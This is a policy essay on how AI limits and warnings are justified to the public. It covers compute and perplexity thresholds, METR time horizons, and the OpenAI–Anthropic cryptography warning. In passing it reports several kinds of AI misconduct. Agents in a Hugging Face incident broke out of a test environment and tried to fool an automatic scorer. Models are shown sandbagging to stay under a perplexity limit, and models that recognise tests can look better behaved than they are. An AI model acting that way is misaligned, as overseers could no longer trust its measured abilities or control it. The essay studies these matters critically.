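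The switch might have helped after 20 July. OpenAI took another nine days to find the last version still running, which suggests that even a leading company had no quick and complete way to stop its own models. This is better evidence for the bill than anything in the press release, and the sponsors couldn't have known it when they wrote the release.

Two amendments would make their claim about the incident much more accurate. Congress could exclude structured tests only while the system stays inside the test environment, and it could state that the rules cover every model above the $100 million threshold, whether or not the company sells it. OpenAI would then have had to report the break-in and prove that it could shut the models down, though Hugging Face would still have had to stop the attack on its own.

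## Limits on AI stated as a single number

Many limits on AI rely on a single number, such as the $100 million of computing power in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a legislator can understand it and an inspector can, in principle, check it. The number stands in for something much harder to measure, usually how capable a model is, and hardly anyone is worried about the spending itself. A journalist can therefore report the rule accurately and still leave readers with the wrong idea of what it is meant to control.

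### Computing power and money

California and the European Union both have such thresholds in force. California's SB 53 has a $500 million threshold for developers' revenue, and it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the same figure as in SB 1047. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as many. The Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

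Researchers estimate the calculations in the first and usually largest stage of training with a simple rule:

**Calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. That would put the model over the European limit but under the Californian one, unless later training more than doubled the total.

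*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators chose this measure. For several years, companies got better models mainly by training bigger ones. Training them took enormous amounts of scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. The amount of computing also roughly predicted how capable a model would be.

Cost thresholds are also meant to spare small companies. But computing gets cheaper. If the price halves in a year, a model that would have cost $110 million to train costs $55 million, and a $100 million threshold no longer covers it, even though it is just as capable.

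Better training methods weaken thresholds based on calculations in the same way. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year had each needed fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some models that advanced the state of the art. If Anthropic counts calculations as SB 53 does, most of the Claude models it released that year aren't frontier models under Californian law. That would surprise a voter who had heard that the law covers the most powerful AI.

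### What perplexity measures

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. (The idea has a history. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested thresholds on computing power and a yearly limit on how fast AI's abilities grow.)

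They favour perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations, and describe it as "our closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The score uses only the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

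**Perplexity = exp( −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N )**

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to one correct token. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25. The natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.386, so the average is also about −1.386. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives 4, which is the score for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect score is 1. A model that gave one correct token 0.5 and the next 0.125 would also score 4, because 0.5 × 0.125 equals 0.25 × 0.25.

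OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call loss. The table converts its figures, assuming natural logarithms, which are standard.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
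| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

The original ChatGPT and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics are only about ten percentage points apart on this test. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This seriously weakens the link between the risk and the measure, so an official who set a limit at 0.70 couldn't tell the public what danger it was preventing.

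OpenAI hasn't asked for 0.70 or any other value. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

The comparison with IQ is less careful, because an IQ score compares a person with other people, while OpenAI's two posts give no perplexity score for people. Readers therefore can't use the metric to judge how far a model exceeds them. The published scores also come from only one kind of text, OpenAI's own computer code. The headline *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) is a fair summary of what Altman and Brockman want, but a reader would naturally assume that they had a scale that included people. Reuters'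 headline, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, encourages the same assumption, though the article later explains that the metric is about predicting tokens.

### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

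The first is that it misses abilities. Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with a capability index that combines results from many tests, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

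| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Someone who took "model IQ" at face value would expect those two models to be about equally clever, and would think that capping the score capped ability.

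Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and it may be less serious now than it was. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a perplexity limit would hardly have slowed the company then. Scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit set today would directly affect the next models.

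Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the score. A company under a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is, which isn't hard to do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite.

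An auditor would notice that, but a company could be subtler. It could train a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million. Those tokens alone would contribute 0.138 to the average, for a total of about 0.89. By this measure, a model that does groundbreaking mathematics would then look close to GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch most tricks by reading the training code and retraining the model to bring out what it can do. But they admit that it may be unclear what counts as a trick, for instance when a company changes how it divides text into tokens.

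The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards have flaws, a model can learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to fool an automatic scorer. This objection is more serious than the first because it suggests that the limit could do harm, not just too little good, but the evidence for it is thin. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated ratings of misbehaviour, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. That fits the idea that more pretraining makes models safer, but he acknowledges that models have also become better at recognising tests, which may make them look better behaved than they are.

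Some reports oversimplified the dispute. IT之家 describes Pachocki's proposal as a speed limit based on pretraining loss, and Lorica's title argues against a *single* speed limit. But Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", as Kaplan says. The objections are strong against a rule that uses perplexity alone, but neither company has proposed one.

Larsen and colleagues examined a similar rule, a promise not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They call it incomplete and possibly easy to game. They also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit lasted, then use them all at once when it ended. They would still welcome the promise if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development and the industry could improve the standard later.

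Kaplan would rather combine several checks. He suggests testing the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring, and wants companies to track how much AI is speeding up their research. He also suggests outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. Together these checks would probably reveal more than perplexity does, but a voter would find them much harder to follow.

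### METR's hours

One test of finished models already gives its results in a unit everyone understands. METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, reports a model's time horizon in hours. It gives people with the right skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it gives the tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results:

**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)**

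Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. If β were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time at three-hour tasks and 90% of the time at tasks of an hour and twenty minutes.

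Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the 12-hour figure does not describe the best model of December.

METR's number measures how hard a task is by how long a person would need to do it. People often take it to mean that the model can work unattended for that long, a mistake Anthropic corrected in a passage that Ftrain reposted. When Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon, only one in a thousand turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR tests models under ideal conditions and real users interrupt them.

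A legislator who mistakenly believes that a model needs 12 hours for a 12-hour task might require a person to check on it every three hours. But the model could finish the task, or do damage, before the first check.

The 2025 forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's long tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge than the short ones, so the hours reflect difficulty as well as length. Even a careful reader can therefore misjudge what "longer" means.

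The time horizon would also make an awkward legal threshold. If a law applied to models above 24 hours, nobody could say whether it covered Opus 4.6, whose true figure might have been as low as 5 hours or as high as 66. Ordinary test scores have a different problem, which is that they stop rising once models approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and a law that applied from 95% would never have covered any model. Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because it has stayed informative as exams became too easy.

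### Experts who must explain themselves

Any of these numbers might also push the experts towards actions they can explain to outsiders. C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* argues that this is a danger because many of the experts' real reasons depend on training that outsiders lack. A good paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby is ill and may be unable to say how. If she may act only on reasons that anyone can follow, she loses the use of part of her skill. For Nguyen, the public lacks this training because nobody has time to learn more than a few fields, not because people are stupid.

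Nguyen builds on a 2002 lecture by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned that transparency leads people to be less truthful. He agrees that experts under loose oversight can do what they think best and invent an acceptable reason to put in the paperwork. AI companies would be able to do this with perplexity, because outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

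When outsiders can check the number, experts start to avoid decisions it doesn't support. The US Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts because the plays it funded sold too few tickets. The endowment couldn't defend the plays on artistic merit, because legislators couldn't assess it. A safety researcher could end up in a similar position if she thinks a new model is more dangerous than its perplexity suggests but can't yet prove it. Her managers could answer that the model is within the limit.

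The number can eventually become the goal. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, but it leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so countries that succeeded this way looked like failures. Kaplan's third objection raises the same problem, since a limit on pretraining would make reinforcement learning look like compliance, whether or not it was safer.

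Nguyen's argument fits some of these limits better than others. His main examples are measures that outsiders imposed because they were easy to understand, and METR's hours and the dollar thresholds resemble those. Perplexity doesn't, since OpenAI's researchers have used it for years to track their own progress. They might still abandon good judgement to stay under a limit, but public ignorance wouldn't be the cause. A limit also doesn't have to replace judgement. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after the successor did worse on safety tests, according to Exame, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A company with a perplexity limit could still make that decision, as long as nobody treated being under the limit as permission to release.

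Nguyen thinks oversight is most justified when a great deal is at stake and the experts are likely to be biased. AI companies make money from the models whose safety they judge, and their own leaders say the technology could escape human control. By his standard, the case for intrusive oversight is much stronger for these companies than for a theatre fund.

### Rules that outsiders can enforce

When a limit isn't a crude number, the public often has to take a company's word for it. In late November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside could know. Nobody outside had seen the original date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger believes the delay was real because Anthropic had also described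 one in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the blogger is inferring this from the company's incentives, and no outsider measured anything. Anthropic's experts may well have had better reasons for six weeks than any formula could supply, though the public can only defer to them.

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations is a worse guide to danger than a good expert's judgment, but an inspector could check a company's figure against its records of chips and electricity. Perplexity can't yet be checked this way. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

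Companies' scores can be compared fairly, at least in some cases. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided into tokens in the same way, and got 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says in a statement quoted by thezvi that these two companies' scores are comparable and that others may need a different unit. PYMNTS's summary reports only that he thinks companies' scores are not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

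Calculations and perplexity also leave out different things. SB 53's count includes the computing a company uses for reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. Better training methods affect perplexity but don't show up in a count of calculations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason. It would be harder for a company to keep a very capable model under both limits than under either one alone.

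How crude a rule can be depends on what happens to a company that crosses the line. Under the EU's law, the company must run tests and file reports, and it can argue that its model is an exception. Specialists then examine the model, which Nguyen would call transparency aimed at experts, and the public needs to know only that the examination took place and who carried it out. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. The threshold will also miss some dangerous small models, as Governor Newsom complained about SB 1047, but the Commission's power to designate models below the line partly makes up for that. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would stop a company from going further until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. A mistake would then do much more harm, either by preventing useful research or by letting through a dangerous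 model that everyone believes is within the limit. That justifies asking for better evidence than anyone has yet published that perplexity tracks danger.

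## Warnings whose evidence is kept secret

OpenAI could let outsiders check its perplexity scores without endangering anyone, but other evidence is harder to share. A company that explained how to break a widely used code would give thieves and spies the method before banks and hospitals had replaced the code. If the company warns the public but keeps the method secret, people have to judge the warning without seeing the evidence. This is the worst form of the expert problem, because even most experts can't check the claim.

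### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint warning of this kind about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private. Much of today's cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Quantum computers, which are still experimental, may one day solve some of them, so governments have for years urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. The companies reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies wanted everyone to switch sooner.

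| Part of the justification | What the companies disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | Some cryptography that protects the internet has mathematical weaknesses, and always has had | Which algorithms are weak, and how much easier it is to attack them |
| Evidence | Researchers at both companies found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | The methods, the models and the dates |
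| Uncertainty | There is no immediate threat to the public, but other labs may make similar discoveries | How soon an attack might become practical |
| Value premise | Defenders should have time to act before attackers learn the details | Who should pay for a faster switch |
| Link from the risk to the measure | The new standards rely on different mathematics, which doesn't share the weaknesses | The analysis behind that claim |

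The last row matters most to an organisation deciding what to do. A hospital manager doesn't need to know which of the old algorithms is weak if she is going to replace them all. The companies had expected to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they moved that date forward to the first half of 2027.

The companies wrote that they had "promptly" told the US government, but readers can't check this because the companies declined to publish exactly when they made the discoveries. Readers have some reason to want the dates, since OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident made the company look quicker than it was.

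### Who vouched for the warning

The strongest support came from governments. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects official ones, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the agency that protects American infrastructure (CISA) issued a joint statement about the discoveries. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies had assessed the situation with the companies and did not name the affected systems.

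Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no details, but said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts.

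Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the American guidance. Two of them were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose support added no independent evidence. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," and called it "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

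The NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat", while the joint statement denied an "immediate and widespread" one. Both can be true, because the denial rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. There could still be a threat that is immediate for a few targets or that spreads later. Few readers would notice this, and officials who knew the facts could have explained which kind of threat they meant.

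### How the press and investors filled the gaps

Rumours had started before any of these statements. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* dates the first to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells". On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The main result was a faster attack by quantum computer, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

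The NSA's warning came two days later and didn't identify the discoveries behind it, so journalists linked it to Anthropic's papers on the new standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the agency's push followed that work. The companies later explained that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

This confusion matters more than a wrong date or name would, because the secret weaknesses are a reason to leave the old cryptography quickly, while the lattice papers are, if anything, a reason for slightly less confidence in the new. A manager who thought the lattice papers had prompted the warning could reasonably have wondered why the NSA was hurrying her onto standards that Anthropic had just found fault with. The distortion came mostly from what the officials had left unsaid, since Otto reported accurately that the attack wasn't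 practical and had asked the NSA for comment.

Other reports exaggerated. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* said American technology firms had warned that the encryption underpinning the internet was "no longer safe". The firms had not written that, though they had called for a faster switch. The headline of MacDonald (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*, exaggerates less, by dropping the word "some".

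The calmer reports could also mislead. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This fairly corrected the rumours, since finding a weakness in encryption is not the same as breaking it. But when companies are keeping evidence secret, "no evidence" can only mean none that these experts had seen. Some people on social media had already wrongly concluded from the harmless lattice papers that there was nothing else to worry about.

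Investors also had to guess, because nobody outside the secret knew whether the cryptography that stops people spending one another's bitcoins relied on one of the weak algorithms. Bitcoin fell by as much as 15% on 3 December, and digital currencies lost about $170 billion in value in a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official's assurance, which the public also couldn't check, that nobody was draining bank accounts and nobody needed to hoard food.

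### A restricted model and a redacted report

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It decided not to offer the model to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It first gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws. Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. It withheld most of the others because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers find it.

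For some of the secret flaws it published a hash, which is a kind of fingerprint for a document. It works like this:

1. The company writes down what it knows and adds some random text.
2. It runs the document through a public formula, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string.
3. When the danger has passed, it publishes the document.
4. Anyone can run the document through the same formula. If the strings match, the company had written exactly that text by the earlier date.

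A hash can show that nobody invented or altered the document afterwards, but not that the document is correct or important. The random text in the first step is there to stop people from guessing what was hashed. In late November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's main lattice paper, posted a hash of the paper's title without adding random text. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, presumably by hashing likely titles until one matched.

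The public could expect to see much of the evidence about Mythos Preview eventually, because repairs normally take weeks or months and a published repair shows that the flaw was real. Outsiders had also used the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on simulated company networks and found that it could sometimes complete a whole attack, though nobody was defending those networks.

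For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR, the group that measures time horizons, had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. This estimate is directly relevant to how soon safety rules need to be in place, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

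That may be a good reason if the details would help every company build powerful models faster, since publishing them could leave less time for safety work. But a company that didn't care about safety would also want to hide them from competitors, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. The public interest in secrecy is much easier to see with an unrepaired software flaw. The redactions also have no obvious end, because no repair will make the information harmless.

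METR could read evidence it wasn't allowed to publish, and it told readers that this evidence was important. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and an evaluator that publicly disagrees with a company is more credible than one that only repeats its conclusions. METR's estimate is therefore better supported than a claim by Anthropic alone would be, even though the public can see little of the support.

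### Are the warnings advertisements?

People have suspected AI companies of boasting in this way since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher then at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the results. That August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

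The fact that GPT-2 now looks harmless doesn't prove that the warning was a stunt. OpenAI had said it was unsure how people would use the model, and a precaution can be reasonable even if nothing goes wrong. The episode is better evidence that calling a product too dangerous to release attracts a lot of attention, and that withholding something achieves little if others can soon build it.

By September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that business was good while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. A warning about cryptography can help with both, because customers can take it as a sign that the models are excellent at mathematics, and officials can take it as a sign that the company is responsible. Anthropic's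 shares, which had recently started trading, rose on the day bitcoin crashed. But shares in AMD, a chipmaker that had found no cryptographic weaknesses, also rose, so this isn't strong evidence that investors rewarded the warning.

Such warnings can also reduce a company's sales and prompt government intervention, so a company that only wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave up some by limiting its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The government had already used an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. After the companies disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses, the NSA asked them to suspend that research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

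These costs make it less likely that the companies invented the danger, but they don't rule out exaggeration. Restricting a product can make customers want it more, and a company may think a reputation as the leader is worth a few months of lost sales.

### Judging experts without their evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five things a layperson can consider when judging experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of their competence, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right. A layperson who can't follow an argument can still watch a debate and notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Secrecy removes most of this evidence, because critics can't object to a method they haven't seen.

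Non-specialists can judge some track records because, as Goldman pointed out, a claim that only specialists can assess today may become one that anyone can assess later. For example, anyone can check an eclipse prediction by seeing whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day, even though few people can calculate the date.

Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. For a second expert who agrees with the first, the calculation is:

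**New odds that the claim is true = old odds × (chance the second expert would agree if it were true ÷ chance she would agree if it were false)**

Suppose a reader, after hearing from the companies, thinks there is a 50% chance that the claimed weakness is real. A government mathematician then studies the method and confirms the weakness. If she would confirm a real weakness 90% of the time and one that doesn't exist 10% of the time, the reader should now be 90% sure. But if she had only passed on what the companies told her, she would have agreed whether or not the weakness was real, so the reader should still be 50% sure, however many others repeat the claim in the same way.

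Elizabeth Anderson advises people to look at experts' credentials, honesty and consensus, and also at whether they handle evidence responsibly. Responsible experts submit their work to others who could find mistakes, and change their minds when someone finds one. She thinks a person with basic education and internet access can often find out whether experts do this.

All this is about whether experts deserve to be believed. Onora O'Neill distinguishes that from whether people believe them. In her 2002 lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she objected to the common complaint that society needs more trust, because trusting a liar is a mistake, and so is refusing to trust someone honest and competent. People need evidence that helps them judge whom to trust. O'Neill has since argued that those who want to be trusted should make themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back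 anything a customer doesn't like.

### Applying the tests to the cryptography statement

Anthropic has a good track record on this subject, as far as anyone can check. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. On Matthew Green's cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that attacks like the one on HAWK are very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A method that only speeds up an attack, like the one on AES, is harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, and an expert may have to judge whether it does.

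The company also described its lattice papers fairly. It called the attack impractical, and a new group of 21 academic and industry cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, agreed. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, told ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, so he has an interest in defending them, but the rest of the group reached the same conclusion. OpenAI has published less work of this kind to judge it by, and its account of the Hugging Face incident counts against it.

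The NSA's record is mixed. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that it had planted a weakness in a standard random-number generator, so a suspicious reader might wonder whether it wants everyone to move to cryptography that it can read. But cryptographers in many countries have publicly scrutinized the new standards for years. A spy agency also normally benefits from keeping quiet about weaknesses in codes its targets still use, and the NSA gave up some of that advantage by warning people.

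The companies' interests are a reason for caution, and so are the interests of many people who commented on the warning. Otto quotes the chief security officer of Keyfactor calling the NSA's alert "yet another wake-up call". He may well be right, but he had good commercial reasons to agree, because Keyfactor sells tools for managing digital certificates and keys, which organisations need when they switch.

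The statement is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it first appears. The two rival companies wrote only that they had separately found "weaknesses". If they found the same flaw, that would be excellent evidence, but if each found a different one, neither has confirmed the other's. How much the NCSC's support adds depends on what its staff did. Whitehouse called the discovery valid but didn't tell reporters whether British mathematicians had checked it themselves, so the right ratio in Goldman's calculation is probably above one by an unknown amount. The US agencies worked on their assessment with the companies, which gave the agencies access to the details but made them less independent. Still, these agencies employ many skilled cryptographers and would be embarrassed to disrupt thousands of networks over a mistake, so it would be unreasonable to think the weaknesses don't exist.

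The statement does worst on openness to criticism. For the lattice papers, Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and then published the proofs so that others could test them. For the secret weaknesses, the companies named no outside cryptographer who had examined the work, published no hash, and promised no date for releasing the details. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but she didn't vouch for the findings.

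### How much the secret has to support

After applying these tests, a reader still has to decide what to do, and that depends on how much of the case relies on the secret evidence. The case for switching to post-quantum cryptography was already public. Quantum computers might break the old methods, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. President Trump had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 before the companies' warning. Someone who believed nothing in the companies' statement would still have good reasons to switch.

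The case for switching faster depends on the secret evidence, and the people closest to that evidence don't seem to agree on how fast to switch. OpenAI and Anthropic want to finish by mid-2027. Britain plans to switch its most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035, a timetable Whitehouse called "sufficient". Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative opposition, said it was too long. The difference between the companies' timetable and Britain's may be only practical, since a young technology company can replace its systems more easily than a health service can. It may also mean that the NCSC considers the discovery less serious than the companies do. Voters and most legislators can't tell which explanation is right, although they may have to pay for a faster timetable.

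The companies also defended continuing their own research into breaking codes in their statement, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that others would find them anyway. Those arguments are reasonable, but the agencies that confirmed the weaknesses didn't endorse continuing the research, and if the New York Times is right, the NSA wanted the opposite. A reader who trusts the warning because the NSA backed it shouldn't extend that trust to the rest of the statement. Announcing that a weakness exists may also encourage other people to look for it, which is another reason to seek an independent opinion on whether the research should continue.

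The companies could give the public much better evidence without revealing the method. A few members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which already advises on how to disclose breaks according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*, could study the findings in confidence. They could then publish a signed opinion on whether the weaknesses are real and how urgently people need to act. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, so the companies might reasonably keep the number small. With almost no effort, the companies could also publish a hash of the findings and the dates they reported them. Once most organisations had switched, the companies could release the documents, and anyone could check them against the hash to see what the companies had known in December 2026 and how promptly they had told the government.

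## Legislators who are briefed and citizens who deliberate

Most people who heard the warning about cryptography got only a headline and had nobody to question. Legislators can ask for a briefing, and a few citizens spend several days with experts when a government, university or company invites them to discuss AI. These two groups have a better chance than other non-specialists of understanding a justification in full. Researchers have studied them fairly often, but have usually measured their attention or opinions rather than their understanding.

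### How well informed officials feel

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and townships. They questioned 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Just over half (52%) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

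Yet 72% thought the country would benefit from rules to make sure AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some officials must have wanted such rules while feeling unqualified to decide on them. That isn't unreasonable, since a person can want safe medicines without knowing how to run a drug trial, but whoever writes the rules needs to know more.

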